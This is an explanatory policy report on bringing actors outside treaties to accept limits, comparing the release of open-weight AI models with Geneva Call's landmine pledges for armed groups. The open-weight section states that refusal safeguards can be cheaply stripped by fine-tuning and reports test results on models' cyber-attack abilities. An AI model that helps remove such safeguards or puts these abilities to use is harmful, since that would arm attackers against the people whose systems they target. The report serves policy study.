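# Getting actors outside any treaty to accept limits on dangerous technology

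## Who stands outside a treaty, and why open-weight AI models raise the question

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds only those that consent to it, a rule set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A government usually consents by signing the text and then ratifying it through whatever procedure its constitution requires. States can also leave most arms treaties after giving notice. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines.

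A few rules bind states that never signed a treaty on the subject. A practice that nearly all states follow and regard as law becomes customary law, which also binds the rest, except those that objected from the start. The UN Security Council can also impose duties on every UN member, as it did in 2004 when it required them all to prohibit non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Even these duties rest on consent, since states accept the Council's powers when they join the UN. No customary law or Security Council requirement covers the release of AI models.

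Companies and private individuals cannot join treaties. They are bound indirectly, when a state that has joined keeps its promise to forbid something by passing a statute that applies to everyone under its jurisdiction. If that state never joined, or does not enforce its statute, the treaty does not constrain them in practice.

An outsider is a state, armed group, company or person that has not joined an agreement or is not allowed to. Some states refuse to join. The United States, Russia and China could join the Mine Ban Treaty but never have. Taiwan has a large chemical industry but cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the UN system treats the government in Beijing as China's only representative. Armed groups, meaning organised armed bodies outside any state's control, cannot join these treaties either, even when they govern territory and lay mines in it. Companies can also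 be outsiders. A firm that manufactures DNA to order is not a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, and whether it has to check its orders depends on the country where it works. The most numerous outsiders are individuals, such as a programmer who posts encryption software online from a home computer without having signed any agreement or representing anyone else.

### Reaching an outsider without a treaty

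The most direct approach is to ask the outsider for a pledge. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, asks armed groups to sign a Deed of Commitment, a written promise to respect a humanitarian rule, and to accept monitoring. No court enforces these pledges, so they depend on the signer wanting something in return, which may be recognition, a better reputation abroad, or help clearing mines from land where its supporters live.

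For companies, limits are more often industry standards. Firms in a trade agree on a practice, and customers, insurers and funders gradually come to expect it. Some DNA companies screen their orders on this basis, though no law yet requires them to. A firm that ignores the standard saves the cost of compliance and can take the customers that others turn away, so the standard's effect depends heavily on how much of the market the compliant firms hold.

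The remaining approach is to cut off something the outsider needs. The United States does this with advanced chips and the machines that make them, and its rules extend to goods made abroad with American technology. This approach doesn't require goodwill, but it works only if the outsider needs the item and can't get it elsewhere, so the pressure fades as substitutes appear. In practice, these methods are combined. A standard with little support of its own can become hard to ignore once a payment company or a large supplier refuses to deal with anyone who breaks it.

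Any of these attempts succeeds if the outsider agrees to the limit and complies with it, and would not have done so without the attempt. The agreement may be grudging. For example, a foreign manufacturer that obeys American export rules because it cannot replace American machines has still accepted a limit its own government never imposed.

The hard part is showing that the outsider would not have complied anyway. Suppose ten armed groups sign a pledge against landmines and nine of them keep it for five years. If eight of those nine had already given up mines before anybody approached them, the pledge changed the conduct of one group at most, even though 90% of the signers complied. Those who would have complied anyway are more likely to sign, which is called the selection effect. The effect of the pledge is the difference between what the signers did and what they would have done without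 signing. Nobody can observe the latter, so researchers have to approximate it by finding similar groups that did not sign, or by checking whether behaviour changed soon after the signature. Compliance is better evidence that a pledge worked when the signer had to give something up, such as a weapon it was still using or a sale it would otherwise have made.

### What a developer gives away when it publishes weights

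A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts gradually to improve the model's output. The leading models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, stored together as a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Most of the strongest models are hosted, which means the provider keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and change the model.

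Releasing only a model's weights discloses less than open source normally requires. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A person who downloads such a model can use and alter it but could not rebuild it from scratch.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, cites farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and is less partisan, also finds benefits. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, users can run an open-weight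 model without sending data to its maker, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on it because no provider can alter or withdraw it. Some of AISI's safety research also requires access to weights.

That last advantage, that nobody can withdraw the model, is also the danger. The provider of a hosted model can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a failed safeguard, or take the model down. These options all depend on controlling access to the model, and AISI notes that a developer loses them permanently once the weights are public. The developer can delete its own download page, but people who already have the file can keep it, copy it, pass it on, and run it on machines that no outside party monitors.

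Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this safeguard is part of the weights, so anyone who copies the file gets it too. But it can be removed by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on new examples. A hospital might use the same method to adapt a model to medical notes. Removing refusals this way costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who holds the weights. AISI did not need to reverse it in its own tests, because the safeguards on the recent open-weight models it evaluated were barely an obstacle.

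Several different parties handle an open-weight model between training and use, and they do not have the same powers over it:

- The developer trains the model and decides whether to publish it. Nearly all of its influence comes before release, when it can still leave dangerous material out of the training data or hold the weights back.
- A model hub, such as Hugging Face, stores the files and serves the downloads. It can refuse to list a model or remove it later, which makes new copies harder to find and does nothing about old ones.
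- A cloud host runs models on its own computers and sells access to them. Since the largest models need expensive hardware, many people who could legally download one rent it from a host, and that host can monitor customers and cut them off much as the provider of a hosted model can.
- The user puts the model to work. One who runs it on private hardware answers only to the licence terms and the ordinary criminal law.

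One company may have more than one of these roles. Developers of open-weight models often sell access to them too, as do unrelated hosts. AISI tested the open-weight models without using the developers' own services, so those developers could not have stopped the tests.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Open-weight models are months behind hosted models. If they were years behind, limits on hosted models would provide most of the protection, and the outsiders who publish and use open weights would matter less. The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's test score and find when a hosted model first reached it.

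On this measure, AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in cyber ability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Its internal figure for models released from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months. The lower end of the new range comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best hosted models of February. The upper end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, a 32-step exercise that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a hosted model from November 2025. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises and because a model that stalls partway may lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long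 plan going. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, so they are easier targets than well-defended real ones. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 independently and found it level with a February model on cyber, close to AISI's short-task result, and with a December 2025 model overall.

AISI noted that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered the next leading open-weight release, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one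 of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. By October the top open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, put it six to seven months behind, just below the two April models. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and their index differs from AISI's tests, so their higher estimate of the lag is weak evidence that the gap has widened again. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the index, against 157 for a hosted model from March and 162 and 165 for the two April models. By the autumn, open-weight models had therefore made up part of the April jump, but less than half of the distance to the stronger April model.

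The gap looks smaller in general ability. As of May, Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent count. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a hosted model had first reached 93 days earlier, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the Kimi weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka counts only publicly available models. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the gap between open-weight models and the best models in existence is probably larger.

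By restricting hosted models, a government or company can keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation for roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind. In April, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair software before attackers had anything comparable. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind and that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so their comparison calls for some caution. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview. In November, Lee (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for a web browser into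 working attacks before users had received the update.

Defenders can download the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. It also quotes a critic who thinks the benefit to defenders is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital cannot. Whichever side is right, a person looking for a dangerous ability will take the most capable model with the weakest safeguards, so restraint by one company achieves little while a rival publishes one as strong.

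### What governments have agreed about open weights

No treaty limits the publication of model weights, so everyone is still an outsider on this subject. The closest thing to a common position is the Chengdu Statement, which digital ministers of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum adopted on 23 July 2026 (APEC, 2026). The United States and China are among the 21 economies behind it, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). (APEC calls its members "economies" because not all of them are recognised states; Taiwan belongs as Chinese Taipei.) The ministers encourage governments to support open-source models that "employ strong security assurance through development and deployment". They do not define strong security assurance or name any model or ability that developers should keep back. If anything, the statement favours open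 release. A government could cite it to justify testing a model before adopting it, but hardly to justify stopping a company from publishing one.

The United States and China have also dealt with AI directly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026 and again in Washington in September, after which the White House announced two arrangements. One is a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The other is a channel through which the two governments can contact each other about AI incidents; ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes it alongside a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*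 (2026) as saying that the dialogue had begun. As the press describes them, these arrangements help the two governments talk, and do so quickly when something has gone wrong, but they don't limit what a developer in either country may publish.

The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, was also founded in Shanghai in July 2026. It gives governments another place to discuss open weights. The consent rule applies there too, so anything the organization adopts could bind at most its members, and would apply to a developer only through the law of a member state.

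National rules also do little to limit open-weight models. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain hosted models, but The Next Web reports that it so far does not cover open ones. US export controls largely exempt what a developer has already made public. China, whose companies publish the strongest open-weight models, may still introduce its own controls.

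## How Geneva Call gets armed groups to give up landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty (Ottawa Convention) applies to armed groups only through governments. Article 9 requires each member state to punish anyone who uses, makes or keeps anti-personnel mines on territory under its jurisdiction or control. Insurgents already face prison if caught, so one more criminal charge gives them little reason to stop laying mines. Armed groups also had no say in the treaty, and Bongard and Somer (2011) argue in *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* that such groups may not feel bound by rules they neither proposed nor formally accepted.

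Armed groups were laying mines in more countries than governments were. Landmine Monitor, the research arm of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, found mine use by armed groups in at least 28 countries between 1999 and 2009, and allegations of use by 21 governments. Some groups made their own mines. Campaigners concluded that the weapon would not disappear until the groups gave it up too, and in 2000 they founded Geneva Call to ask them to do so. Two insurgent groups in the Philippines were the first to sign up, in March of that year.

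### What a group promises

Geneva Call offers every armed group the same ten articles on landmines, and a group must accept all of them or none. Article 1 bans the use, development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, retention and transfer of anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". It covers any device that explodes when a person approaches or touches it, including a home-made bomb with a tripwire and an anti-vehicle mine that a person's weight can set off. The Mine Ban Treaty covers only mines designed to work that way and lets states keep a few for training, so armed groups accept a slightly stricter rule than states. Armed groups may still use an anti-vehicle mine that only a vehicle can trigger, or a mine that a fighter detonates on command.

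Under Article 2, the group agrees to destroy its stockpiles, clear mines, help victims and warn civilians, or to cooperate with organisations that do these things. The group has no deadline, whereas the treaty gives states four years to destroy their stocks. Article 3 lets Geneva Call and its partners carry out inspections "in all areas where anti-personnel mines may be present". The group consents to these visits when it signs, so Geneva Call doesn't have to ask permission for each one, and only serious security concerns can justify keeping inspectors out.

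Article 4 requires a signatory's leadership to issue orders, train its fighters and discipline those who disobey. By October 2007, when 34 groups had signed, 19 had told Geneva Call that they had issued orders or informed their members, but only nine had reported penalties for violations, such as demotion, expulsion or imprisonment. A signatory also accepts the mine ban as one step towards respecting humanitarian law in general (Article 5) and agrees to promote the deed to other groups (Article 8). Some have done so, including the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), one of the two original Philippine signatories, which raised the subject with Nepal's Maoist rebels.

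Under Article 6 of Geneva Call's Deed of Commitment, signing does not change the group's legal status. The article is meant to reassure governments, which worry that any formal document will make rebels look like a state. Not all of them have been reassured. Turkey objected that Geneva Call's dealings with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which signed in 2006, gave legitimacy to a terrorist organisation.

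The only sanction is in Article 7, which allows Geneva Call to publicise whether the group has complied. How well this sanction works matters for AI, because developers who break voluntary pledges also have little to fear except bad publicity. Under the last two articles, the deed replaces any weaker declaration on mines that the group made before, and it takes effect once the group has signed it and the Canton of Geneva has received it.

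### From first contact to the archive

Armed groups usually sign after long talks. According to Geneva Call (2014), its staff first explain what the law requires, then try to persuade the leaders to reconsider their practice, and only then seek a change of policy. Some groups do not know that humanitarian law applies to them. Groups may also revise their internal codes of conduct or issue a declaration of their own before they are ready to sign the full deed.

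Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* sets two conditions for a signature. The group needs a chain of command that carries orders to every level, and Geneva Call's staff need direct, unimpeded access to its territory. If either is missing, the talks continue but the group cannot sign. These conditions make a signature more meaningful, but they exclude the most fragmented and inaccessible groups. In Senegal's Casamance region, for example, Geneva Call found military commanders who acted independently of the movement's political leaders, so a promise from the leaders might not have bound the fighters.

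Some groups refuse to give up landmines, which are cheap, because they argue that they need them against an army with far more firepower. Others want the government to give something up in return, such as indiscriminate bombing or cluster munitions. A few support the ban but will not sign because independent monitors could not reach their territory, so they could not disprove a false accusation.

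Signing can help bring mine clearance to a group's territory. Deminers in southern Sudan told Geneva Call that the Sudan People's Liberation Movement's signature in 2001 helped release money, because many donors would fund clearance only where mines were banned. In Western Sahara, the British organisation Landmine Action began survey and disposal work a few months after the Polisario Front, the territory's independence movement, signed in 2005. No international humanitarian mine clearance had been under way there before.

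On 15 December 2003, the CNDD-FDD, a Burundian rebel movement, signed Geneva Call's pledge to give up landmines while Burundi's ambassador to Switzerland watched. Signings usually take place in the Alabama Room of Geneva's City Hall, where governments adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864. The group's political and military leaders sign, Geneva Call countersigns, and the government of the Canton of Geneva signs as custodian and puts a copy in its archives. Legally, the document is a unilateral declaration by the group, so it is not a contract with Geneva Call and places no obligation on the Canton. The ceremony gives the leaders some of the dignity of a treaty signing without the legal recognition.

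A group can also sign elsewhere. Abdullahi Yusuf, president of Puntland, a self-governing region of Somalia, signed at Eldoret in Kenya on 11 November 2002, according to the copy in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Geneva Call, Puntland State of Somalia Adhering to a Total Ban*.

Once a group signs, Geneva Call now agrees a plan with it that sets a date for each step, such as issuing an order or completing a training course. The Burundian movement asked for technical help to destroy its mines immediately after signing, but it joined the government before they were destroyed, and they went into the army's stocks. The movement came to power in 2005, and Geneva Call says the movement's earlier pledge made it easier for Burundi to carry out the treaty. Sudan ratified the treaty two years after the southern rebels signed their pledge. A former head of the UN Mine Action Service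 said Sudanese officials would not have felt able to ratify if the rebels had not already committed themselves.

### Three ways of checking

Geneva Call relies on the groups' own reports, on information from third parties and on visits. The groups report by letter, email, telephone and in person, and since 2004 they have had a standard form modelled on the reports that states file under Article 7 of the treaty. By February 2012, 38 of the 41 signatories had reported. The other three had dissolved soon after signing. Bongard and Somer compare this rate of 93% with the treaty's, where all states except one had filed an initial report but only 54% to 79% had filed the annual update in any given year. The comparison favours the groups, since the deed sets no timetable for reports. States' reports also go into a public database, while Geneva Call had published only summaries of what the groups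 told it. But it did review the reports and ask for clarification, which no standing body does under the treaty.

Geneva Call also gets information from people who work near the groups, including deminers, UN staff, ceasefire monitors and local campaigners. In 2004, one of these sources told it about a mine explosion in Sool, a region that both Puntland and neighbouring Somaliland claim. Puntland's mine action centre investigated and traced the explosion to a mine from the late 1980s, and international deminers in the area confirmed this. Such sources often cannot help, however, because local reporters may not know what kind of device exploded and aid workers may stay silent to protect their staff. The treaty gives outside monitors no formal role, but its members have come to accept Landmine Monitor's reports as part of the process, so in practice the treaty and Geneva Call depend on some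 of the same observers.

The two systems differ most over visits. Under Article 8 of the treaty, a state that suspects another of cheating can ask it for clarification through the UN Secretary-General. If no satisfactory answer arrives within 28 days, the matter can go to a meeting of the member states, which can vote by majority to send a fact-finding mission. By 2012, no state had formally used this procedure, despite credible allegations against several members. Few diplomats want to accuse another government this way, because doing so is a hostile act. Geneva Call can decide by itself to send a mission. By 2012, its staff had visited 29 signatories, mostly on routine trips to give training or watch the destruction of stockpiles, and no group had turned them away. Of the 12 signatories they had not visited, seven had dissolved soon after signing, and governments had denied access to the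 other five.

A government can block the inspection of a group that has agreed to it. In 2007, Turkey accused the PKK of continuing to lay mines. The group denied it and invited international inspectors, but Turkey would not cooperate, so the inspection never took place. Local partners made some enquiries and concluded that most of the explosions came from bombs detonated on command, which Geneva Call's Deed of Commitment allows.

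The treaty's members can speak collectively, which Geneva Call cannot do. In December 2025, they rejected Ukraine's claim that it could suspend its obligations during the war, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. Their decision stated the law clearly but did not provide for inspectors.

### The record to 2012

By February 2012, Geneva Call had asked six signatories to explain allegations against them. All six replied, four of them after an internal investigation. Bongard and Somer report that, with one exception, Geneva Call found no conclusive evidence that any signatory had used, made, acquired or transferred banned mines. Both authors worked for Geneva Call, as did the colleague who wrote the account of the Philippine missions, so the organisation was largely judging its own work.

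Many of the signatories may also have had little to give up. Of the 34 groups that had signed by October 2007, Geneva Call listed 16 that had used mines or had allegedly done so. The other 18 had no reported history of mine use. Geneva Call also wrote that its first signatories were perhaps the easiest to engage, so which groups chose to sign may explain much of this record.

Destroying stockpiles is stronger evidence, because the groups gave up usable weapons. Signatories had destroyed more than 20,000 mines by 2012, though much of that total probably came from one group, the Polisario Front. Geneva Call's *About us* lists 20,493 mines destroyed by the Front alone by January 2019, when it destroyed the last of its stock. The Front observed a ceasefire with Morocco throughout those years, so it could spare its mines more easily than a group at war.

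### Puntland, 2007

In November 2006, UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Somalia reported that Ethiopia had sent Puntland 180 anti-personnel mines and 340 landmines of an unspecified kind. Puntland was preparing to fight the Islamic Courts Union, which controlled most of southern and central Somalia. Puntland and Ethiopia both denied the report. If it was right, Puntland had broken its Deed of Commitment with Geneva Call, and Ethiopia had broken the Mine Ban Treaty.

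Geneva Call asked the UN experts for their sources and for the types of mine involved, but they did not reply. Other organisations in Somalia could neither confirm nor disprove the shipment, although some doubted other parts of the experts' report. Security problems and a shortage of stockpile specialists then delayed a visit until July 2007, about eight months after the allegation appeared.

Puntland's military commander let the team inspect stockpiles in several of the camps the UN report had named. In Galkayo, the inspectors found 12 anti-vehicle mines and a large quantity of unsafe ammunition, including rockets and white-phosphorus bombs, but no banned mines. In Garowe, they found the 48 anti-personnel mines Puntland had declared in 2004. Geneva Call concluded that there was no evidence of a violation.

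This is weak evidence that the shipment never happened. Anti-personnel mines are small and easy to move, and Puntland had months to hide or distribute them. Bongard and Somer acknowledge that it is hard to know whether a group has declared all its stocks. Specialists working with the Puntland authorities destroyed another 460 mines after the first 48. Some of those 460 may have turned up later or come from places outside the army's control, but the number suggests that the 2007 visit covered only a small part of what was in the region.

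The mission led Geneva Call to bring in the Mines Advisory Group, a British demining organisation, which destroyed the 48 mines with Puntland's mine action centre in July 2008. Puntland had been waiting nearly four years for this because of insecurity and a lack of donor interest. On the Ethiopian side, the presidents of two successive meetings of the treaty's members wrote to the UN experts but got no answer, and nobody sent a fact-finding mission.

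### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, 2002 and 2009

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) fought the Philippine government on the southern island of Mindanao. In 2000 and 2001, soon after the MILF signed Geneva Call's deed banning anti-personnel mines, the army blamed it for ten incidents involving improvised mines. The MILF asked for an independent investigation. The defence ministry advised against one throughout 2001 on security grounds. When a team arrived in April 2002, the ministry did not let its foreign members, who included the technical experts, visit the sites, so only the Filipino members travelled to Mindanao.

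The main finding came from the MILF itself, which admitted that its fighters had defended their camps with home-made bombs set off by pulling a string. It believed this counted as command detonation and was therefore allowed. The investigators disagreed, arguing that command detonation required an electronic trigger because a string left behind by retreating fighters can become a tripwire. The MILF agreed to stop using the devices, and Geneva Call published the findings. Bongard and Somer report no other violations.

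The MILF seems to have misunderstood the ban rather than secretly broken it. Geneva Call responded by discussing technical definitions in more detail before groups sign, involving military commanders in the talks and translating the deed into the groups' languages. A group's leaders can only enforce a rule if they and their fighters agree on what it covers.

More serious allegations followed in 2008, when the government and the MILF failed to sign a planned agreement and heavy fighting resumed. From August to October, the Philippine press carried reports, mostly from the army and police, of MILF landmines. Geneva Call collected the details and asked the MILF about each incident. The MILF either denied involvement or said the device was not a banned type. There were few independent witnesses because most residents had fled the area.

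The government cleared a visit only after both sides had suspended military operations in July 2009. The team went in November, more than a year after the first reports. It included Eric David, a Belgian professor of international law, and a technical specialist from the Mines Advisory Group, as Geneva Call (2009) announced. Representatives of both sides accompanied the investigators for security, which may have made some witnesses cautious. The investigators had to establish whether anyone had used anti-personnel mines, whether the MILF was responsible, and, if so, whether its commanders had known or should have known.

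The team found that someone had used anti-personnel mines in two incidents and probably in a third, but it could not prove who. Several armed groups were active in the area. The team thought that forces associated with the MILF were probably involved in one incident, but it did not find that the MILF had violated the deed. A record of no proven violations can therefore include cases in which a signatory's fighters probably laid mines.

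Still, few rebel movements have let outsiders investigate them this closely during a conflict. The MILF accepted the recommendations, including one to write the mine ban into its code of conduct. At a 2014 meeting of signatories, a senior MILF official said that it had done so through a general order in response to the missions. Geneva Call also presented the report publicly at the MILF's Camp Darapanan, according to GMA News' *Group wishes success for peace between Aquino govt, MILF*.

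### More groups, more subjects and less publicity

Geneva Call has since written four more deeds, on the protection of children (2010), sexual violence and gender discrimination (2012), health care (2018), and starvation and food insecurity (2021). By November 2014, 46 groups had signed the landmine deed and 53 had signed at least one deed. Geneva Call said then that all but one of the landmine signatories had kept to the ban, but noted new allegations against two. The latest total on its timeline is from January 2019, when more than 60 groups had signed at least one deed.

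According to its annual report, *Preserving Humanity on All Fronts*, Geneva Call was in contact with 186 armed groups in 2025, far more than the number that made a promise. It obtained 15 new written commitments in six countries: Myanmar, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Sudan, Sudan, Iraq and Yemen. These cover subjects such as famine, access for aid workers and the environment. Geneva Call also carried out nine full reviews of how well groups were keeping earlier commitments. In Myanmar, an outside evaluation found changes in behaviour, but the annual report's main example is one member's statement that his group had stopped executing captured fighters and banned underage recruits.

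Many of the new commitments are unilateral declarations rather than standard deeds. Groups signed four in South Sudan and four in the Congo in 2025, about half of the 15 new commitments. The annual report also describes three declarations on child protection and education in the Sahel. A declaration can fit local circumstances and a group's willingness to commit, and it can be a first step towards a deed. It also gives Geneva Call something to offer where its two conditions for a deed are hard to meet, as in the Sahel, where command structures are fragmented and governments increasingly treat contact with armed groups as a crime. But declarations make the standard less uniform. In 2007, Geneva Call considered the deed better than unilateral declarations because it came with a ceremony, a custodian and provisions for enforcement and accountability.

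Much of the follow-up is also confidential. In 2025, Geneva Call held eight private sessions in which it gave armed groups feedback on their compliance, using its own monitoring data and the views of local communities. When it confirms a violation of a deed, it first asks the group's leaders privately to correct it. It would consider breaking off talks, reporting the violations publicly or repudiating the deed only if a group persistently refused to address serious violations, and it says this has never happened. It has published findings, as in the MILF case, but it has never used publicity to punish a signatory that would not cooperate.

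This caution is reasonable, because a group that expects public embarrassment may close its territory to inspectors, and civilians would then lose whatever protection the talks had given them. But outsiders cannot tell from Geneva Call's silence whether a group has complied, has corrected a violation in private or is still under investigation. At the 2014 meeting, for example, Geneva Call disclosed that two landmine signatories faced new allegations but did not name the groups, so journalists and the people living near them could not check what happened next.

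Armed groups now lay mines in more countries than they did when Bongard and Somer wrote. Landmine Monitor confirmed such use in only four countries in 2010–2011, the lowest number since it began counting. Its *Major Findings* (2025) lists 13 countries, ten of which belong to the treaty. Armed groups from only two of the 13, India and Myanmar, had signed the landmine deed by 2012.

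## Which armed groups sign, and whether signing changes what they do

The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army (SPLM/A), which fought the Sudanese government in the south of the country, signed Geneva Call's landmine deed in October 2001. Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, citing a Geneva Call officer, report in *International Conventions and Non-State Actors* that the group had already stopped using mines by then. It would probably have laid no mines after 2001 even without the deed, so its restraint is not evidence that signing changed its behavior. Signing did help bring in money for mine clearance, and may have made it easier for Sudan to join the Mine Ban Treaty.

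Selection can also make a pledge look weaker than it is. Geneva Call mostly approaches groups that have used mines. If the groups that sign are the ones most inclined to use mines, they could lay as many as other groups and still lay fewer than they would have without the deed. A simple comparison of the two would miss this reduction. Geneva Call (2007) also counted nine groups that had banned or limited mines without signing, either on their own or in a ceasefire agreement with the government.

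### A game between a government and an armed group

Gleditsch and colleagues set out the incentives as a game between a government and an armed group in conflict with it. The two sides move in this order:

1. The government decides whether to join the Mine Ban Treaty.
2. The armed group decides whether to sign the deed.
3. If only the group has signed, the government gets a second chance to join.
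4. Each side that has signed decides whether to comply, without knowing what the other will do.

A side that complies by giving up mines loses a military advantage, *w*, which the other side gains. Breaking the pledge carries a penalty, *c*, which comes from getting caught. The government gains *r* in reputation if it joins before the group signs, gains nothing if it joins afterwards, and loses 2*r* if the group signs and it still refuses. The group's reputation doesn't depend on whether it signs, on the assumption that nobody expects armed groups to sign humanitarian agreements.

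A signatory complies if *c* is greater than *w*. The authors call a player "nice" if *c* is twice *w* and "mean" if *c* is half of *w*, and each side knows only its own type. (The main text of the preprint gives these two values the wrong way round, which would make the "nice" player cheat. Its appendix has them right, as does an earlier version of the paper, Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues (2011).)

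In this game, a group's only reason to sign is to push the government into giving up mines too. Suppose mines are worth 12 to the government and 10 to the group, and *r* is 8. Once the group has signed, the government loses 16 in reputation if it refuses to join but only 12 if it joins and complies, so it joins. The group gives up 10 and gains 12 if the army stops using mines, so signing is worth it if the group thinks the chance of that is above 10/12, or about 83%. A "mean" group, which plans to cheat, risks only 5, so it signs more readily than an honest group and needs to think the chance is only above 42%.

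The government may also wait on purpose. If it joins first, it gains 8 points in reputation, but the group then benefits from the army's restraint without promising anything, so the group never signs. If the government waits, it gives up those 8 points for a chance to gain 10 from the group's restraint. With these numbers, waiting is the better choice if the government thinks the group is more than 80% likely to comply.

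Sudan fits this account, since the government joined two years after the SPLM/A signed, but most other cases do not. Of the 41 groups that had signed by 2009, five signed after their government had joined, which never happens in the game. Another 33 signed while their government stayed outside the treaty, although a group in the game would foresee the refusal and not sign. Only three groups, one in Sudan and two in Iraq, signed first and had their government join afterwards. Somalia, which had 17 of the 33, has since joined. Myanmar, India, Iran and Morocco were still outside in late 2025, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Most signatories must therefore have wanted something other than the government's signature.

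### When a signatory keeps its promise

The compliance part of the game is more useful because it does not depend on why the group signed. Suppose a group would lose 10 points by giving up mines and 20 if it were publicly exposed as a cheat. If the chance of exposure is 30%, the expected loss from cheating is only 6, so the group does better to cheat. The two losses are equal at 50%, so the group complies only if the chance of exposure is higher than that. The same calculation applies to an AI developer that could break a safety pledge unobserved.

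In general, a group does better by complying only if the chance of exposure is greater than what it loses by complying divided by what it loses if exposed. If an army offensive raises the value of mines to 25, the group gains by cheating even when exposure is certain, so more inspection won't deter it. A group that kept its promise during a ceasefire may therefore break it when fighting resumes, even if the deed and the monitoring haven't changed.

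This calculation leaves out the risk that an honest group will face false accusations it cannot disprove. *Can International Humanitarian Law Restrain Armed Groups?* (Konaev and Fazal, 2018) reports that the Free Aceh Movement, which fought for independence from Indonesia, decided not to sign for this reason, because the Indonesian government would not allow verification missions. The paper reports similar situations in Chechnya and Turkey.

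GAM's fear of false blame makes complying less attractive. Suppose a group that has given up mines still has a 30% chance of taking the blame for somebody else's. If it complies, it now loses 10 from giving up mines plus an expected 6 from false blame, so it will comply only if cheating has more than an 80% chance of being exposed. It can avoid both losses by not signing. Inspectors make the deed more attractive to an honest group because they make cheating riskier and can clear a group that has done nothing wrong. Without inspectors, an honest group may refuse to sign even though a dishonest one does.

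### What the data show about mine use

To test whether signing changes behaviour, Gleditsch and colleagues collected data on pairs of governments and armed groups in about 20 countries where Geneva Call worked. The data have one observation per pair per year, starting in 2000 at the earliest and ending in 2009. There are 666 observations, but the main estimates of landmine use cover only 310 for governments and 266 for armed groups. The data include only groups whose conflict with the government killed at least 25 people in battle in at least one year since 1989.

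The authors estimated the effect of signing in two ways. The first compares signatories with non-signatories, adjusting for recorded differences such as the group's size, whether it controlled territory and whether fighting was under way. The second, a trivariate probit model, estimates three outcomes together: whether the government joined the treaty, whether the group signed the deed, and whether mines were in use. It tries to remove the selection effect by allowing unrecorded causes of signing to overlap with unrecorded causes of mine use.

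In the results below, a negative number means signing is associated with less mine use. The standard error, in brackets, shows how imprecise each estimate is.

| | Without correcting for selection | Correcting for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of joining the treaty on a government's mine use | −0.65 (0.23) | −0.55 (0.44) |
| Effect of signing the deed on an armed group's mine use | 0.04 (0.31) | −1.02 (0.47) |

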